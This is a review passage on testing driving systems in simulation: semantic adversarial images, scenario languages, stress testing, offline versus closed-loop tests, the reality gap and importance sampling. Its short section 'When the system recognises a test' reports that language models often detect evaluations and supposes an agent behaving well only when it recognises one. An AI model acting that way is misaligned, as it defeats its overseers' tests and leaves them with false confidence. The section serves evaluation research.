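In a second experiment, a small network had to recognise cows on the road in a driving simulator. It was 95% accurate on images kept out of training. The researchers varied the cow's position, rotation and colour, and most of the misclassified images they tried led to a collision. In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi and colleagues added such images to the training data. The retrained networks were about 92% accurate on the validation images. The car still hit the cow in the difficult positions, but it recognised the cow sooner and braked earlier, so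 it was moving more slowly when it hit, which a count of collisions would not show.

### Scenarios as programs

The two braking experiments varied a few settings around one obstacle. Real traffic involves several road users who move and react, and a list of separate ranges describes it poorly. Scenic is a programming language for describing such scenes. A tester might write that a parked car stands 10 to 30 m ahead, turned up to 5 degrees from the direction of the lane, and that a pedestrian steps out from behind it. Each run of the program picks values at random and passes one concrete scene to the simulator. The tester can also require, for instance, that the pedestrian is hidden from the camera at the start.

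VerifAI, a toolkit by Dreossi, Seshia and others, connects such a program to a search like those used for single images. It scores each run against a temporal-logic requirement instead of using the classifier's loss, and it doesn't need gradients from the simulator.

Someone still has to write the scenarios and requirements. In *SPHINX*, Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that this becomes difficult as the number of road users and possible interactions grows.

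Adaptive stress testing makes its choices during the run instead of fixing them all at the start. At each time step, the search picks a disturbance, such as a pedestrian speeding up or a sensor reading being slightly off. It looks for the most probable series of disturbances that ends in a failure:

maximise log p(a₁) + log p(a₂) + … + log p(a_T), over runs that end in a failure.

Here a_t is the disturbance at step t, and p(a_t) is its probability in normal conditions, given what has happened so far. Suppose a pedestrian causes a crash by doing three unusual things in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 20, so the sequence has a probability of 1 in 8,000. If a single sudden step with a probability of 1 in 1,000 also causes a crash, the search scores it higher. The score usually also rewards near misses. The search often uses reinforcement learning, or a tree search that does more runs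 on the branches that look promising.

Starting positions also matter in these searches, since a small change in where vehicles start can lead to a completely different drive. Liang and colleagues therefore combine their search for likely and dangerous starting positions with a separate tester that controls the other road users during the simulation. They use the results of each drive to help choose the next starting positions.

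### Scenarios from crash reports

Crash records describe dangerous situations, and language models can now turn the written reports into simulations. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) started with 2,295 crashes of automated vehicles reported to the US regulator NHTSA. It excluded reports with blacked-out descriptions, then kept only crashes in which both vehicles were going straight or turning, because the simulator could reproduce those easily. That left 235 crashes, 214 of them at intersections and only nine in work zones.

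They grouped the 235 crashes into 20 clusters by similarity, to get 20 varied tests instead of many copies of the most common one. For each cluster, the language model GPT-5.2 rewrote the report to fit what the simulator could do, converted the new description into settings such as speeds and distances, and revised the settings after a first run to bring the two vehicles closer together.

Of the 20 scenarios, 17 matched the road type, movements and work-zone status of their cluster. Four led to a collision on the first run. The model revised the other 16 once, and the smallest gap between the vehicles shrank in 14 of them. However, the vehicles stayed at least 5 m apart in 14 of the 16 revised scenarios, so most of these weren't near misses.

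All four immediate collisions were in scenarios with a work zone, though in one of them the model had added the work zone by mistake. The driving program often hit traffic cones, which it handled worse than vehicles. A tester who sampled the crash reports at random could easily have missed this problem, because fewer than 4% of the 235 crashes involved a work zone.

The scenarios are new situations based on the reports, not reconstructions of the crashes. When a report contained no useful description, the model made one up. The driving program followed fixed rules and had no camera, so these tests do not show how a classifier would have labelled the cones.

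Other systems use language models to write the scenario program itself. In *PCASim*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same plain-language requests and scored the resulting programs for accuracy and completeness. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 80, DeepSeek-R1 74 and Qwen2.5-Plus 63, but the test used only six scenes.

SPHINX starts from the failures of the driving network under test. It records which parts of the image affected the network's decision, how uncertain the network was and how abruptly its steering and braking changed. A model that reads images and text diagnoses the problem, and a language model writes new scenarios that should trigger the same problem. SPHINX rejects scenarios in which no driver could have avoided the crash.

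Do and colleagues retrained four driving networks on these scenarios and tested them on five kinds of dangerous situation, such as a vehicle cutting in or driving the wrong way. One of the networks, TransFuser, completed 31% of the test scenarios without an infraction before retraining and 88% after. Retraining it on scenarios from two earlier methods gave 65% and 50%. The test set combined scenarios from all the methods, so each retrained network probably had an advantage on the scenarios that resembled those it was trained on.

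Do and colleagues argue that many failures aren't caused by failing to detect something in the image. A network may detect an oncoming car but steer only slightly to the left in each frame, too little to avoid it, and no test of labels would find this error.

### Recorded images and closed-loop tests often disagree

Closed-loop tests are slow, so developers would like to know whether they can rely on recorded images instead. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, ran both kinds of test on three networks that predict a steering angle from images of the road. They chose 90 scenarios so that every pair of values for the simulator's 32 settings appeared at least once.

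In the recorded test, the simulator produced a sequence of images with the correct steering angle for each, and a network passed if its average error was below 2.5 degrees. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the car and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the centre of its lane. The researchers chose the thresholds to match. At 30 km/h, a car travels 22.5 m in 2.7 seconds, and a 2.5-degree error in direction over that distance puts it about a metre to the side.

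| Network | Passed both | Passed recorded test only | Passed closed-loop test only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The two tests disagreed in 46% of scenarios for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda. In all but two of these disagreements, the recorded test gave the more favorable result. Those two were close to the thresholds, and the cars would have drifted farther on a longer road.

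Across the three networks, the cars failed the closed-loop test in 224 of 270 runs. The test on recorded images flagged only 74 of those failures, but its warnings were reliable, with just two false alarms. Passing the recorded test was weak evidence that a car would pass in the closed loop, since 77% of the 194 runs that passed it failed there, only slightly below the 83% failure rate for all runs.

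The recorded test missed so many failures because it does not let small errors build up. In one scenario, the error was below 1 degree on every image, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 m from the centre of its lane. A car that stays 1 degree off course is a metre to the side after about 57 m, or seven seconds at 30 km/h. In the recorded test, every image shows the road from the correct position, so an error on one image has no effect on the next.

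Ul Haq and colleagues also tried to save simulation time by looking for conditions in which the recorded test would be good enough. After simulating more than 700 scenarios for about 350 hours, they found no rule that predicted agreement more than 71% of the time. One rule did predict disagreement well. On curved roads, the two tests disagreed about Autumn 95% of the time. The rules for the three networks had little in common, so a developer couldn't reuse one network's rules for another.

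These networks date from 2016, and newer ones should steer much better. The results also concern steering, where errors tend to add up. In the emergency-braking study, by contrast, AlexNet misclassified the image and the car still stopped in time. Tests on recorded images can therefore make a system look safer than it is if its small errors accumulate, and less safe than it is if it has time to recover from them.

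### What can pixel-level tests add?

Tests of driving systems often attack perception by altering sensor inputs, and Kim and colleagues complain that planning has received less attention as a result. Combining a pixel-level search with a system-level requirement is harder. In 2017, Dreossi and colleagues named several pixel-level methods as possible additions to their image search. A year later, they suggested using such algorithms to search over semantic changes. They didn't run a pixel-level attack in either braking experiment.

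With the region of uncertainty, such a search would take much less computation, because the tester would attack only the pictures in which an error could cause a collision. In the braking example, the attack would also have to hide the obstacle in 15 pictures in a row. If it worked on 90% of pictures independently, it would hide the obstacle in all 15 only about 21% of the time. Successive pictures look alike, so the true figure could be much higher. The tester can find out only by attacking the whole sequence and running the simulation.

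Certificates could be more useful here than for single pictures. An attacker who needs a half-second miss has to change the label in all 15 pictures, so one certified picture is enough to interrupt the miss. If the fifth picture has a certificate and the controller brakes as soon as it detects something, small perturbations can delay braking by at most four pictures. The car then travels about 1.9 m farther and still stops in time from 17 m. If the controller waits for three detections in a row before it brakes, guaranteeing that it brakes takes three certified pictures in a row.

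Such a guarantee would cover only that exact approach to that obstacle. If the car were slightly to one side, every picture would change by more than the usual budget, and the certificates would no longer apply. A tester could use the certificates to show that an attacker with access to the camera's data can't cause a crash in a particular recorded drive, but not that the car is safe on that road.

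The rest of the system can also weaken an attack. For example, Wang and colleagues found that several cars have a memory for road signs. A test of the classifier alone would not have included this memory.

Testers can also skip the images and put errors directly into the driving program's information about its surroundings. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Gu, Koufos and colleagues (2026) tested a driving program that followed fixed rules. They ran each simulated scenario twice, once with correct information and once with errors in the positions and speeds that the program received. The errors represented the effects of fog, rain or darkness.

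In the simplest set-up, the rate of safety-relevant perception errors was similar on a motorway (15.3%) and a roundabout (19.5%), but the collision rate was 0.8% on the motorway and 6.8% on the roundabout. There were about 20 perception errors per collision on the motorway and about three on the roundabout. These ratios are rough, because some of the collisions might have happened without any errors, but they fit the braking example, in which the same missed detection is harmless or disastrous depending on how much room the car has.

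This kind of test identifies which errors in position or speed are dangerous, and it is fast because the simulator doesn't have to draw anything. It can't show whether a real camera and classifier would ever make those errors. A tester could then use a pixel-level or semantic search to look for images that produce the errors that lead to collisions, and ignore the other errors.

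## Do failures found in simulation happen in the real world?

A classifier's mistake on a rendered image is useful to a developer only if the classifier would also make it in the corresponding real situation. The reality gap is the difference between what a simulator produces and what the real situation produces. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two errors that this gap can cause. A false alarm is a failure that happens only in the simulator, perhaps because a rendered bus looks like plastic. False confidence occurs when the system passes in the simulator but fails in reality because the simulator leaves out something that makes the task hard.

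False alarms are much easier to measure than false confidence. A search returns a short list of failures, and researchers can recreate each of them in the real world. To measure false confidence, they have to recreate passes, and there are usually far more of those. Suppose a system fails 20 of 1,000 simulated tests and passes the other 980. If 2% of those passes would be failures in reality, there are about 20 hidden failures, as many as the simulator found. But researchers who recreate five of the passes have a 90% chance of seeing no failure at all. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%, they would need 149 real tests in a row without a failure. Even then, they would miss failures caused by conditions the simulator can't draw, such as a certain kind of glare.

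### Rebuilding rendered scenes in a real room

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) checked simulated failures of an image classifier against real photographs. Its tool places a 3D model of an object in a rendered scene, varies settings such as pose, zoom and background, and records the classifier's predictions. The classifier was ResNet-18, a small network that classifies 69.8% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly.

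The researchers first rendered each object in an easy pose on a white background. The classifier recognised the baseball and the lemon every time, but the bowl only 17.5% of the time and the mug 13.4%. In ImageNet photographs, it recognised 84% of bowls and 42% of mugs. So these two 3D models, or the views of them, were hard for the classifier before the researchers changed anything.

Accuracy depended heavily on the background. Averaged over the objects, it was a fifth as high in front of a grey pier as in a factory yard. The researchers then tested the mug in 408 environments. The classifier recognised it best in front of skies, fields and mountains, and worst indoors and in cities, where one would expect to find a mug. Clutter is the likely reason, because accuracy fell as the number of edges in the background rose. Some failures occurred only when two settings were combined. For example,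 the classifier generally recognised an orange at double size, but failed at that size in one sunlit mountain scene.

Next, they covered eight objects with seven animal skins, such as zebra and crocodile. On images the classifier had labeled correctly with the original surface, the new skin cut accuracy by 90% to 95%. The wrong labels usually matched the skin better than the shape.

The best-known experiment began when researchers noticed that a classifier did worse if the inside of a rendered mug was visible. They guessed that mugs in the training photographs usually contain coffee, so they filled the rendered mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The predicted label stayed the same for every mixture at only 20.7% of the camera positions. Coffee made "coffee mug" the most likely prediction, adding water shifted the predictions towards "bucket", and adding milk shifted them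 towards "cup" or "pill bottle". Nothing else in the scene changed, so the liquid must have caused these shifts, at least for the rendered mug.

To compare these simulations with reality, Leclerc and colleagues modelled a studio room in 3D and carefully matched its shape, materials and lighting. They searched over realistic positions and rotations of objects in the room. For each object, they chose five renderings that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong. They then recreated each rendering with the real object in the real room and photographed it. A phone app laid the rendering over the camera's view to help them align the object. In 85% of cases, the classifier was either right on both the photograph and the rendering or wrong on both.

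Choosing equal numbers of passes and failures makes this figure more informative. If the simulated results were unrelated to the real ones, they would agree about 50% of the time, however accurate the classifier was. In a sample with 95% passes, unrelated results could agree about 90% of the time, because nearly all of both would be passes. So 85% is good evidence that the renderings predicted the classifier's mistakes in this room.

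However, a simulator that agrees with reality 85% of the time can still miss most real failures. Suppose that 85% of simulated failures and 85% of simulated passes are real. (The two rates could differ, since 85% is only their average.) In 1,000 scenes with 100 simulated failures, 85 of those failures would be real and 15 would be false alarms. But 135 of the 900 simulated passes would be failures in reality, so the simulator would find only 85 of the 220 real failures, or 39%.

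The room was also close to the best case for a simulator, because the researchers had built the virtual copy to match it. They didn't make real copies of the 408 backgrounds, the animal skins or the drinks, so the 85% is weak evidence about those experiments. It also reflects only whether the classifier was right, so a rendering labelled "bucket" and a photograph labelled "pill bottle" would count as agreement because both labels are wrong.

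Metal objects such as the hammer and the drill matched reality less well than the bowl, the mug and the sandal. The usual way of scanning an object doesn't measure how shiny it is, and tends to record reflections as part of its colour. A highlight on a scanned hammer can therefore stay in place when the camera moves, which it wouldn't do on a real hammer. Leclerc and colleagues adjusted the surfaces by hand and think better adjustment might improve agreement, though they say this needs a fuller study.

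### A pedestrian on a test track

Simulation and reality are harder to match for a moving car, because small differences affect everything that follows. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a real car that ran Baidu's Apollo software. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They wrote the scenario in the Scenic language and varied when the pedestrian started, the distance walked before the pause, and the length of the pause. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian.

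About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. The researchers chose two unsafe tests, three that were safe but close to unsafe ones, and two that were comfortably safe. They ran these seven tests a total of 23 times on a track in California, using a dummy on a motorised platform. The two tests that were unsafe in simulation were unsafe in five of their eight runs on the track, and in one of these the car hit the dummy. The five tests that were safe in simulation were safe in 14 of 15 runs. The exception was a run of one of the borderline tests, in which the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy, compared with 5.85 m in simulation.

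These results suggest that most of the simulated failures were worth investigating, but they are much weaker evidence about the passes. One unsafe run in 15 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.2% and 32%. All five runs of the comfortably safe tests were safe, but that could easily happen even if a quarter of such runs were unsafe. More precise estimates would require many more runs. Setup took eight people half a day and each run took 10 to 15 minutes, so 149 runs would take 25 to 37 hours of track time after setup.

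The study is also only indirectly about image classifiers. Apollo detected obstacles with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The researchers attributed just one of the six unsafe runs, the collision, to a failure to detect the pedestrian. They attributed another to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would go, and the other four to poor planning, in which the car alternated between giving way and pushing ahead.

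### Scaled cars and a rover

Smaller vehicles allow many more test runs. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used a one-sixteenth-scale car on an 11 m indoor track and a simulated copy of both. Three networks steered the car using its camera images. The researchers corrupted these images during driving in 19 ways, such as with noise, blur and artificial fog, each at five strengths. Each of the 285 combinations of network, corruption and strength ran for one lap in the simulator and one on the track.

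They scored how badly and how early the car left the road. The score was the same in both places for 165 combinations, worse in the simulator for 44 and worse on the real track for 76. Of 86 laps that the car completed without fault in simulation, 25 were failures on the track. By subtraction, roughly 18 of the 199 simulated failures were false alarms. (The paper's totals differ slightly from table to table, so this number is approximate.)

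Some of these differences may have nothing to do with the simulator's accuracy. The researchers trained each network design once on simulated images and once on real ones. They therefore compared two different networks on each test, and either could have had weaknesses that the other lacked.

They also found that a network's uncertainty in simulation can help decide which passes to repeat. They measured it by running each network many times on the same image, with random parts of the network switched off each time. Repeating only the passes with above-median uncertainty would have found 21 of the 25 hidden failures with about half the laps. A developer with limited track time could use this method to look for false confidence where it's most likely.

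The result was different for a pixel-level attack that added one fixed pattern to every camera image to push the car off course. In 36 pairs of laps, the score was the same for 20 and worse in simulation for the other 16. One network, Chauffeur, failed 8 of its 12 simulated laps and none of its real ones. Stocco and colleagues suggest that real images vary more, which makes a fixed pattern less effective. They conclude that simulation alone is probably enough for testing such attacks, since it tends to produce too many failures rather than too few.

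A newer study gives good reason to doubt that. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) tested a small rover that steered by camera. Their search placed up to ten small circles of noise in the camera's view, covering less than 10% of the pixels. They ran 600 of these patterns in simulation, chose 30 that drove the rover off its track and 30 that didn't, and tried each once on the real rover. They compared each real run with two simulated runs of the same pattern, for a total of 120 comparisons.

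The rover failed on the real track in 58 of the 61 comparisons where it had failed in simulation, but also in 28 of the 59 where it had passed. The simulated track was a large oval, while the real one had tighter bends that left less room to recover. This difference could explain many of the failures that the simulation missed, and it makes the study a poor measure of the simulator alone.

| Study | Simulated failures that were real | Simulated passes that were failures in reality |
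|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues, full-size car | 5 of 8 (63%) | 1 of 15 (7%) |
| Stocco and colleagues, scaled car, corrupted images | about 181 of 199 (91%) | 25 of 86 (29%) |
| Sohail and colleagues, rover, patches of noise | 58 of 61 (95%) | 28 of 59 (47%) |

The last two studies deliberately disturbed every image, so the percentages in the last column aren't estimates for ordinary driving. But they show that a simulator can produce few false alarms and still create a lot of false confidence.

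Sohail and colleagues also report a recall of 0.67, so the simulator predicted 67% of the rover's real failures. This number depends on their choice to test equal numbers of patterns that passed and failed in simulation. In a typical run of their search, about 70% of the patterns failed in simulation, which would give a recall of 82% at the same error rates. If only 10% had failed, recall would be 18%. A recall figure from one set of tests therefore can't be applied to another with a different share of simulated failures.

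### When the same test gives different results

Simulation and reality disagree partly by chance. If a test ends in failure 30% of the time, both in reality and in a perfect simulator, one simulated run and one real run will agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Fremont and colleagues repeated some tests on a track that had been unsafe in simulation. One of these was unsafe in two of its four track runs, so no simulator could have predicted each run reliably. In another test, the smallest distance between car and pedestrian ranged from 3.4 m to 14.4 m across runs.

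To separate chance from the reality gap, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs five times each, using the dummy's actual movements from the track and identical settings for every repeat. They compared the paths using a distance measure that equals 1 when two paths are a metre apart throughout. The simulated paths differed from one another by 0.17 to 0.37 on average, and from the real path by 0.90 to 1.39. Most of the difference between simulation and track was therefore due to the reality gap, though chance accounted for some of it. For instance, the simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator modelled a slight uphill slope badly.

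The simulator was deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same outputs, so the variation must have come from the driving software or from the timing of messages between the two programs. A single simulated test can therefore be misleading even when the simulator works perfectly. The rover study, for example, simulated every pattern twice, and 61 of the 120 runs were failures. Since 61 is odd, at least one pattern must have caused a failure in one run and not in the other.

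Results can also differ between simulators. Stocco and colleagues cite a study by Borg and others that found low agreement between two simulators on the same tests. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues describe two methods that run each test in several simulators and trust the results they share, but warn that agreement between simulators doesn't imply agreement with reality. For example, if two simulators both leave out the sun's reflection on a wet road, a car could pass the test in both and still crash on a real road.

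### Is the problem the picture or the car?

A simulator can get the camera's view wrong or the car's movement wrong. To separate the two, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested a scaled car in four ways:

- Everything is simulated.
- A real car drives around a room, but its software receives rendered images.
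- A real car drives and its software receives real camera images, with virtual obstacles drawn into them.
- Everything is real.

The second set-up removes errors in how the simulated car moves, and the third also removes most errors in how the scene looks. The third came closest to reality on every measure, and differences in how the scene looked affected the car's behaviour more than differences in how the car moved. This gives people who test classifiers a reason to add virtual objects to real images when they can, instead of rendering the whole scene.

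The balance may differ at higher speeds, where tyres and weight matter more than for a toy-sized car in a laboratory. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares simulated and real stunts, such as spinning a car round while it reverses. The real car reached 5.6 m/s and the simulated one 12.8 m/s. Measurements of the path's shape carried over directly, but turning rates did so only after a correction for speed. The comparison also exposed a defect in the simulator that neither the simulated nor the real data would have revealed alone. The simulator's errors in sideways acceleration and in how far the car leaned were inconsistent with each other, because a real car leans more when it accelerates sideways more.

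The software tested can also differ from the software in the car. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports the experiences of engineers at several companies who test driving systems. One points out that a network may behave differently after developers shrink it to fit a vehicle's computer. A test of the original network could then give the wrong answer about the one in the car, even if the test is accurate in every other way.

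### How much of this have researchers measured?

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 peer-reviewed studies of the reality gap in driving, published since 2018. Of these, 179 try to reduce the gap, 222 report some kind of evaluation, and 132 compare simulated results directly with real ones.

Most of these evaluations do not measure whether the system would pass or fail. While 107 studies measure sensor data or perception and 34 measure safety outcomes such as collisions, only eight report a pass rate or how often a human driver had to take over. This matters because a more accurate image may have no effect on what the car does, while a small timing error can turn a near miss into a crash. The reviewers call for sets of paired simulated and real runs, with counts of how many passed in both, failed in both, passed only in simulation, and passed only in the real world. Regulators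 have also begun to recommend comparing simulations with physical tests.

Until such data exist, it's safer to use simulation for comparisons than for predictions. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a set of simulated driving tests, pairs each altered scene with an ordinary one at the same place and with the same traffic. Its paper doesn't argue that the results carry over directly to real roads. But if a system drives well in the ordinary scene and badly in the altered one, the alteration is the probable cause, since any flaws in the graphics affect both scenes. (A flaw in how the simulator draws the altered part could still mislead.)

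### Do more realistic simulators agree better with reality?

Newer simulators build scenes from recordings of real drives instead of hand-made 3D models. Neural reconstruction turns the recordings into a scene that a tester can view from new positions. Gaussian splatting, a popular version, represents the scene as many soft, coloured blobs. A learned world model generates what the sensors would record next, given what has happened so far and what the car does.

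The output can look very convincing, but there's much less evidence that it makes test results more accurate. In the review, 18 studies score how closely a set of generated images or videos resembles a set of real ones, more than twice as many as report pass rates. The engineers in *In the Driver's Seat* say Gaussian splatting still has trouble with materials, reflections and objects that change shape. This is their opinion rather than a measurement, but the trouble with materials and reflections is similar to what happened with the scanned metal objects in the studio room.

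A developer can compare a simulator's reconstructed view with the original recording only where the original car drove. In a closed-loop test, the car under test may swerve or brake late, and its view then differs from anything in the recording. Many failures begin this way, so a close match along the recorded route is weak evidence that the simulator reproduces them accurately. For a world model, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues suggest checking new viewpoints, the reactions of other road users, consistency over time, and whether the simulated camera and lidar agree.

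Stocco and colleagues used a neural network to make simulated images look real, then trained a second network on the converted images to estimate their car's position on a track from its camera images. On real images, the estimates were off by 2.34 cm on average, or 4% of the track's width. The converted images must have preserved the shape of the road well, so they were accurate for at least this narrow purpose. But this doesn't establish that a car would pass and fail the same tests on converted images as on real ones.

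Neural reconstruction has plausibly narrowed the gap between simulation and the real world, especially near the recorded route, but most of the measurements needed to check this are missing.

### What theory can guarantee

For classifiers, there is a mathematical limit on how far apart simulated and real error rates can be. Ruiz and colleagues, who searched for simulated faces that fool face-recognition networks, borrow it from Ben-David and colleagues. It applies to problems with two labels, such as "same person" and "different people". For any classifier f in a family of classifiers H:

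real error of f ≤ simulated error of f + D + λ.

Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of simulated images and some fraction of real ones. D is the largest difference between those two fractions across all pairs in H. λ is the lowest total of simulated and real error that any single classifier in H can achieve, so it is small if one classifier can do well on both kinds of image. For example, with a simulated error of 1%, D = 0.05 and λ = 0.02, the real error is at most 8%.

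In practice, D can be too large for the formula to be useful, because neural networks can learn to tell renderings from photographs. If H contains two networks that agree on every photograph and disagree on every rendering, then D = 1 and the formula's upper bound on the real error is above 100%.

Even a small D would reveal little about a single failure, because every quantity in the formula is an average over many images. Suppose a search finds one simulated face, with a long nose and a tucked-in jaw, that the network doesn't recognise from the side. Random sampling would almost never produce that exact face, so it adds practically nothing to the simulated error. A real person with that face would add practically nothing to the real error either, so the formula holds whether or not the network recognises that person.

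Checking whether a particular failure found in simulation also happens in the real world requires real data, such as the photographs that Ruiz and colleagues left out of training to create a known weakness.

### When the system recognises a test

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks by reading text and taking actions, may behave differently in a simulation because they work out that they are being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as the more likely of the two to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats. The experiment measured only whether models recognised tests,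 not whether they behaved differently in them. But if an agent behaved well only when it recognised a test, its results would give false confidence however accurately the simulator reproduced the task. An image classifier may also respond differently to rendered images, but only because the pixels differ, so better rendering can in principle solve the problem.

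## What can a test result prove about safety?

A developer might claim that a classifier never misses a stop sign in daylight, or only that it rarely does. One failure disproves "never" if the tester's label is right. It is much weaker evidence against "rarely", because that claim is about the probability of failure in actual use. A scene that fools the classifier every time adds almost nothing to that probability if the scene almost never occurs.

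A developer can fix a failure without knowing how often it occurs. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated city traffic around Autoware, an open-source driving system. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at one position relative to Autoware's vehicle, Autoware replanned its path, hit an error and got stuck. The researchers reported the bug, and Autoware's developers fixed it.

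### No failures in random scenes

Suppose a system fails in a share p of scenes, and a tester draws n scenes independently from the conditions of actual use. The chance that the system passes all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is

p ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. After 1,000 scenes without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If one of the 1,000 scenes ends in failure, the bound rises to about 0.47%.

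This rule requires the scenes to be independent. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 1,000 in 33 seconds, but they mostly show the same road in the same light, so they are closer to one scene than to 1,000.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to road miles in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. If R is the probability of completing a mile without a failure and C is the required confidence, the number of failure-free miles needed is n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R). The table applies this formula at 95% confidence to the report's rates for American drivers. The last column assumes their example of 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

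| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 65 days |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 26 days |

So road tests can show within months that a car crashes no more often than human drivers do, but not that it causes fatal crashes no more often. The figure of 275 million miles assumes no deaths during the test, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. Measuring a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years.

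*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and others for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism doesn't affect the 275 million mile figure, which comes from an exact formula. Kalra and Paddock used the approximation for the 8.8 billion mile figure, but they would expect 96 deaths over that distance, enough for the approximation to work well.

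A bigger problem is that developers keep changing the software. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that a change can require new evidence, and few developers would leave a driving system unchanged for 12.5 years of testing.

### Why a search's success rate isn't a failure rate

If low sun directly behind a sign occurs in one scene in 1,000 and makes a classifier fail half the time, it adds 0.05 percentage points to the failure rate. A tester who runs 1,000 random scenes has a 61% chance of never seeing this failure, and would need about 6,000 scenes for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

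If a classifier fails at a sun position that occurs only once in 1,000 scenes, a search that can move the sun might find the failure almost immediately. The classifier might then fail in half or more of the search's scenes, but those results would not show how rare the condition is. For the same reason, a face-recognition network's 99% accuracy on random simulated faces is consistent with its 36% accuracy on faces that a search produced.

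Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) provide an extreme example in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. They tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in a simulation where another vehicle cuts in front of the truck. In each run, they added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. They drew the errors at random, chose them by adaptive stress testing, or generated them with a diffusion model trained on the most dangerous error patterns found so far.

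| How the errors were chosen | Runs | Share that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2,000 | 0% |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |

By the 3/n rule, the 2,000 random runs put the collision rate below 0.15%. The search's 94.6% is at least 600 times higher for the same planner in the same situation, and it mostly reflects how well the search worked. In tuning runs, changing only the search's learning rate, which sets how quickly it adapts, cut the share of collisions from 96% to 3%.

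The random runs did clearly show that the commercial planner was better than a simple textbook driving model, which crashed in 40.1% of them. But even the 0.15% bound applies only to the assumed errors. Warner and colleagues chose a distribution meant to represent the largest errors that a sensor meeting its specification would make, rather than measuring a real sensor.

### Recovering a rate from a biased search

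Importance sampling estimates a failure rate from scenes that a search has deliberately made more dangerous. It counts each failure less if the search made that scene more likely than it is in actual use:

failure rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum over all n scenes of w(x) · F(x), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

F(x) is 1 if the system fails in scene x and 0 if it passes. Scene x occurs in actual use with probability p(x), and the search draws it with probability q(x). The scene's weight is w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

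In the low-sun example, suppose the search puts low sun in half its scenes instead of one in 1,000. Each low-sun scene then has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. In 1,000 scenes, about 500 have low sun and 250 end in failure. The weighted sum is 250 × 0.002 = 0.5, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.05%, the correct rate. If nothing else causes failures, random sampling would need about 670,000 scenes to estimate the rate this precisely.

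However, the tester has to know that low sun occurs once in 1,000 scenes. If it really occurs once in 100, the true failure rate is 0.5%, ten times the estimate, and no number of simulations would reveal the mistake. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) acknowledges that the probability of a dangerous event is meaningful only insofar as the tester can estimate how often road conditions and driver behaviours occur.

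The search must also give every kind of failure a reasonable chance of appearing. Suppose fog also occurs in one scene in 1,000 and always causes a failure, so the true rate is 0.15%, but the search draws fog only once in a million scenes. A run of 1,000 scenes will almost certainly contain no fog, and the estimate will be 0.05%. If one foggy scene appears, its weight is 1,000, which pushes the estimate above 100%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, warns that an estimate can collapse this way even when the search finds many failures.

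*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) limits the weights by drawing some scenes from natural conditions. If the search supplies a share α of the scenes, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), so with half from each source the largest possible weight is 2. This prevents absurd estimates, but it doesn't help much in finding the fog, which now appears half as often as in ordinary random sampling.

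The 3/n rule assumes that every failure counts equally, so it doesn't apply to weighted results. Dietrich and colleagues derived a bound that does. If half of 1,000 scenes come from the search and none ends in failure, their formula gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.7%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 random scenes. As tests were added in a simulation of adaptive cruise control, their bound approached the true failure rate faster than the ordinary one did.

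### How much faster is it?

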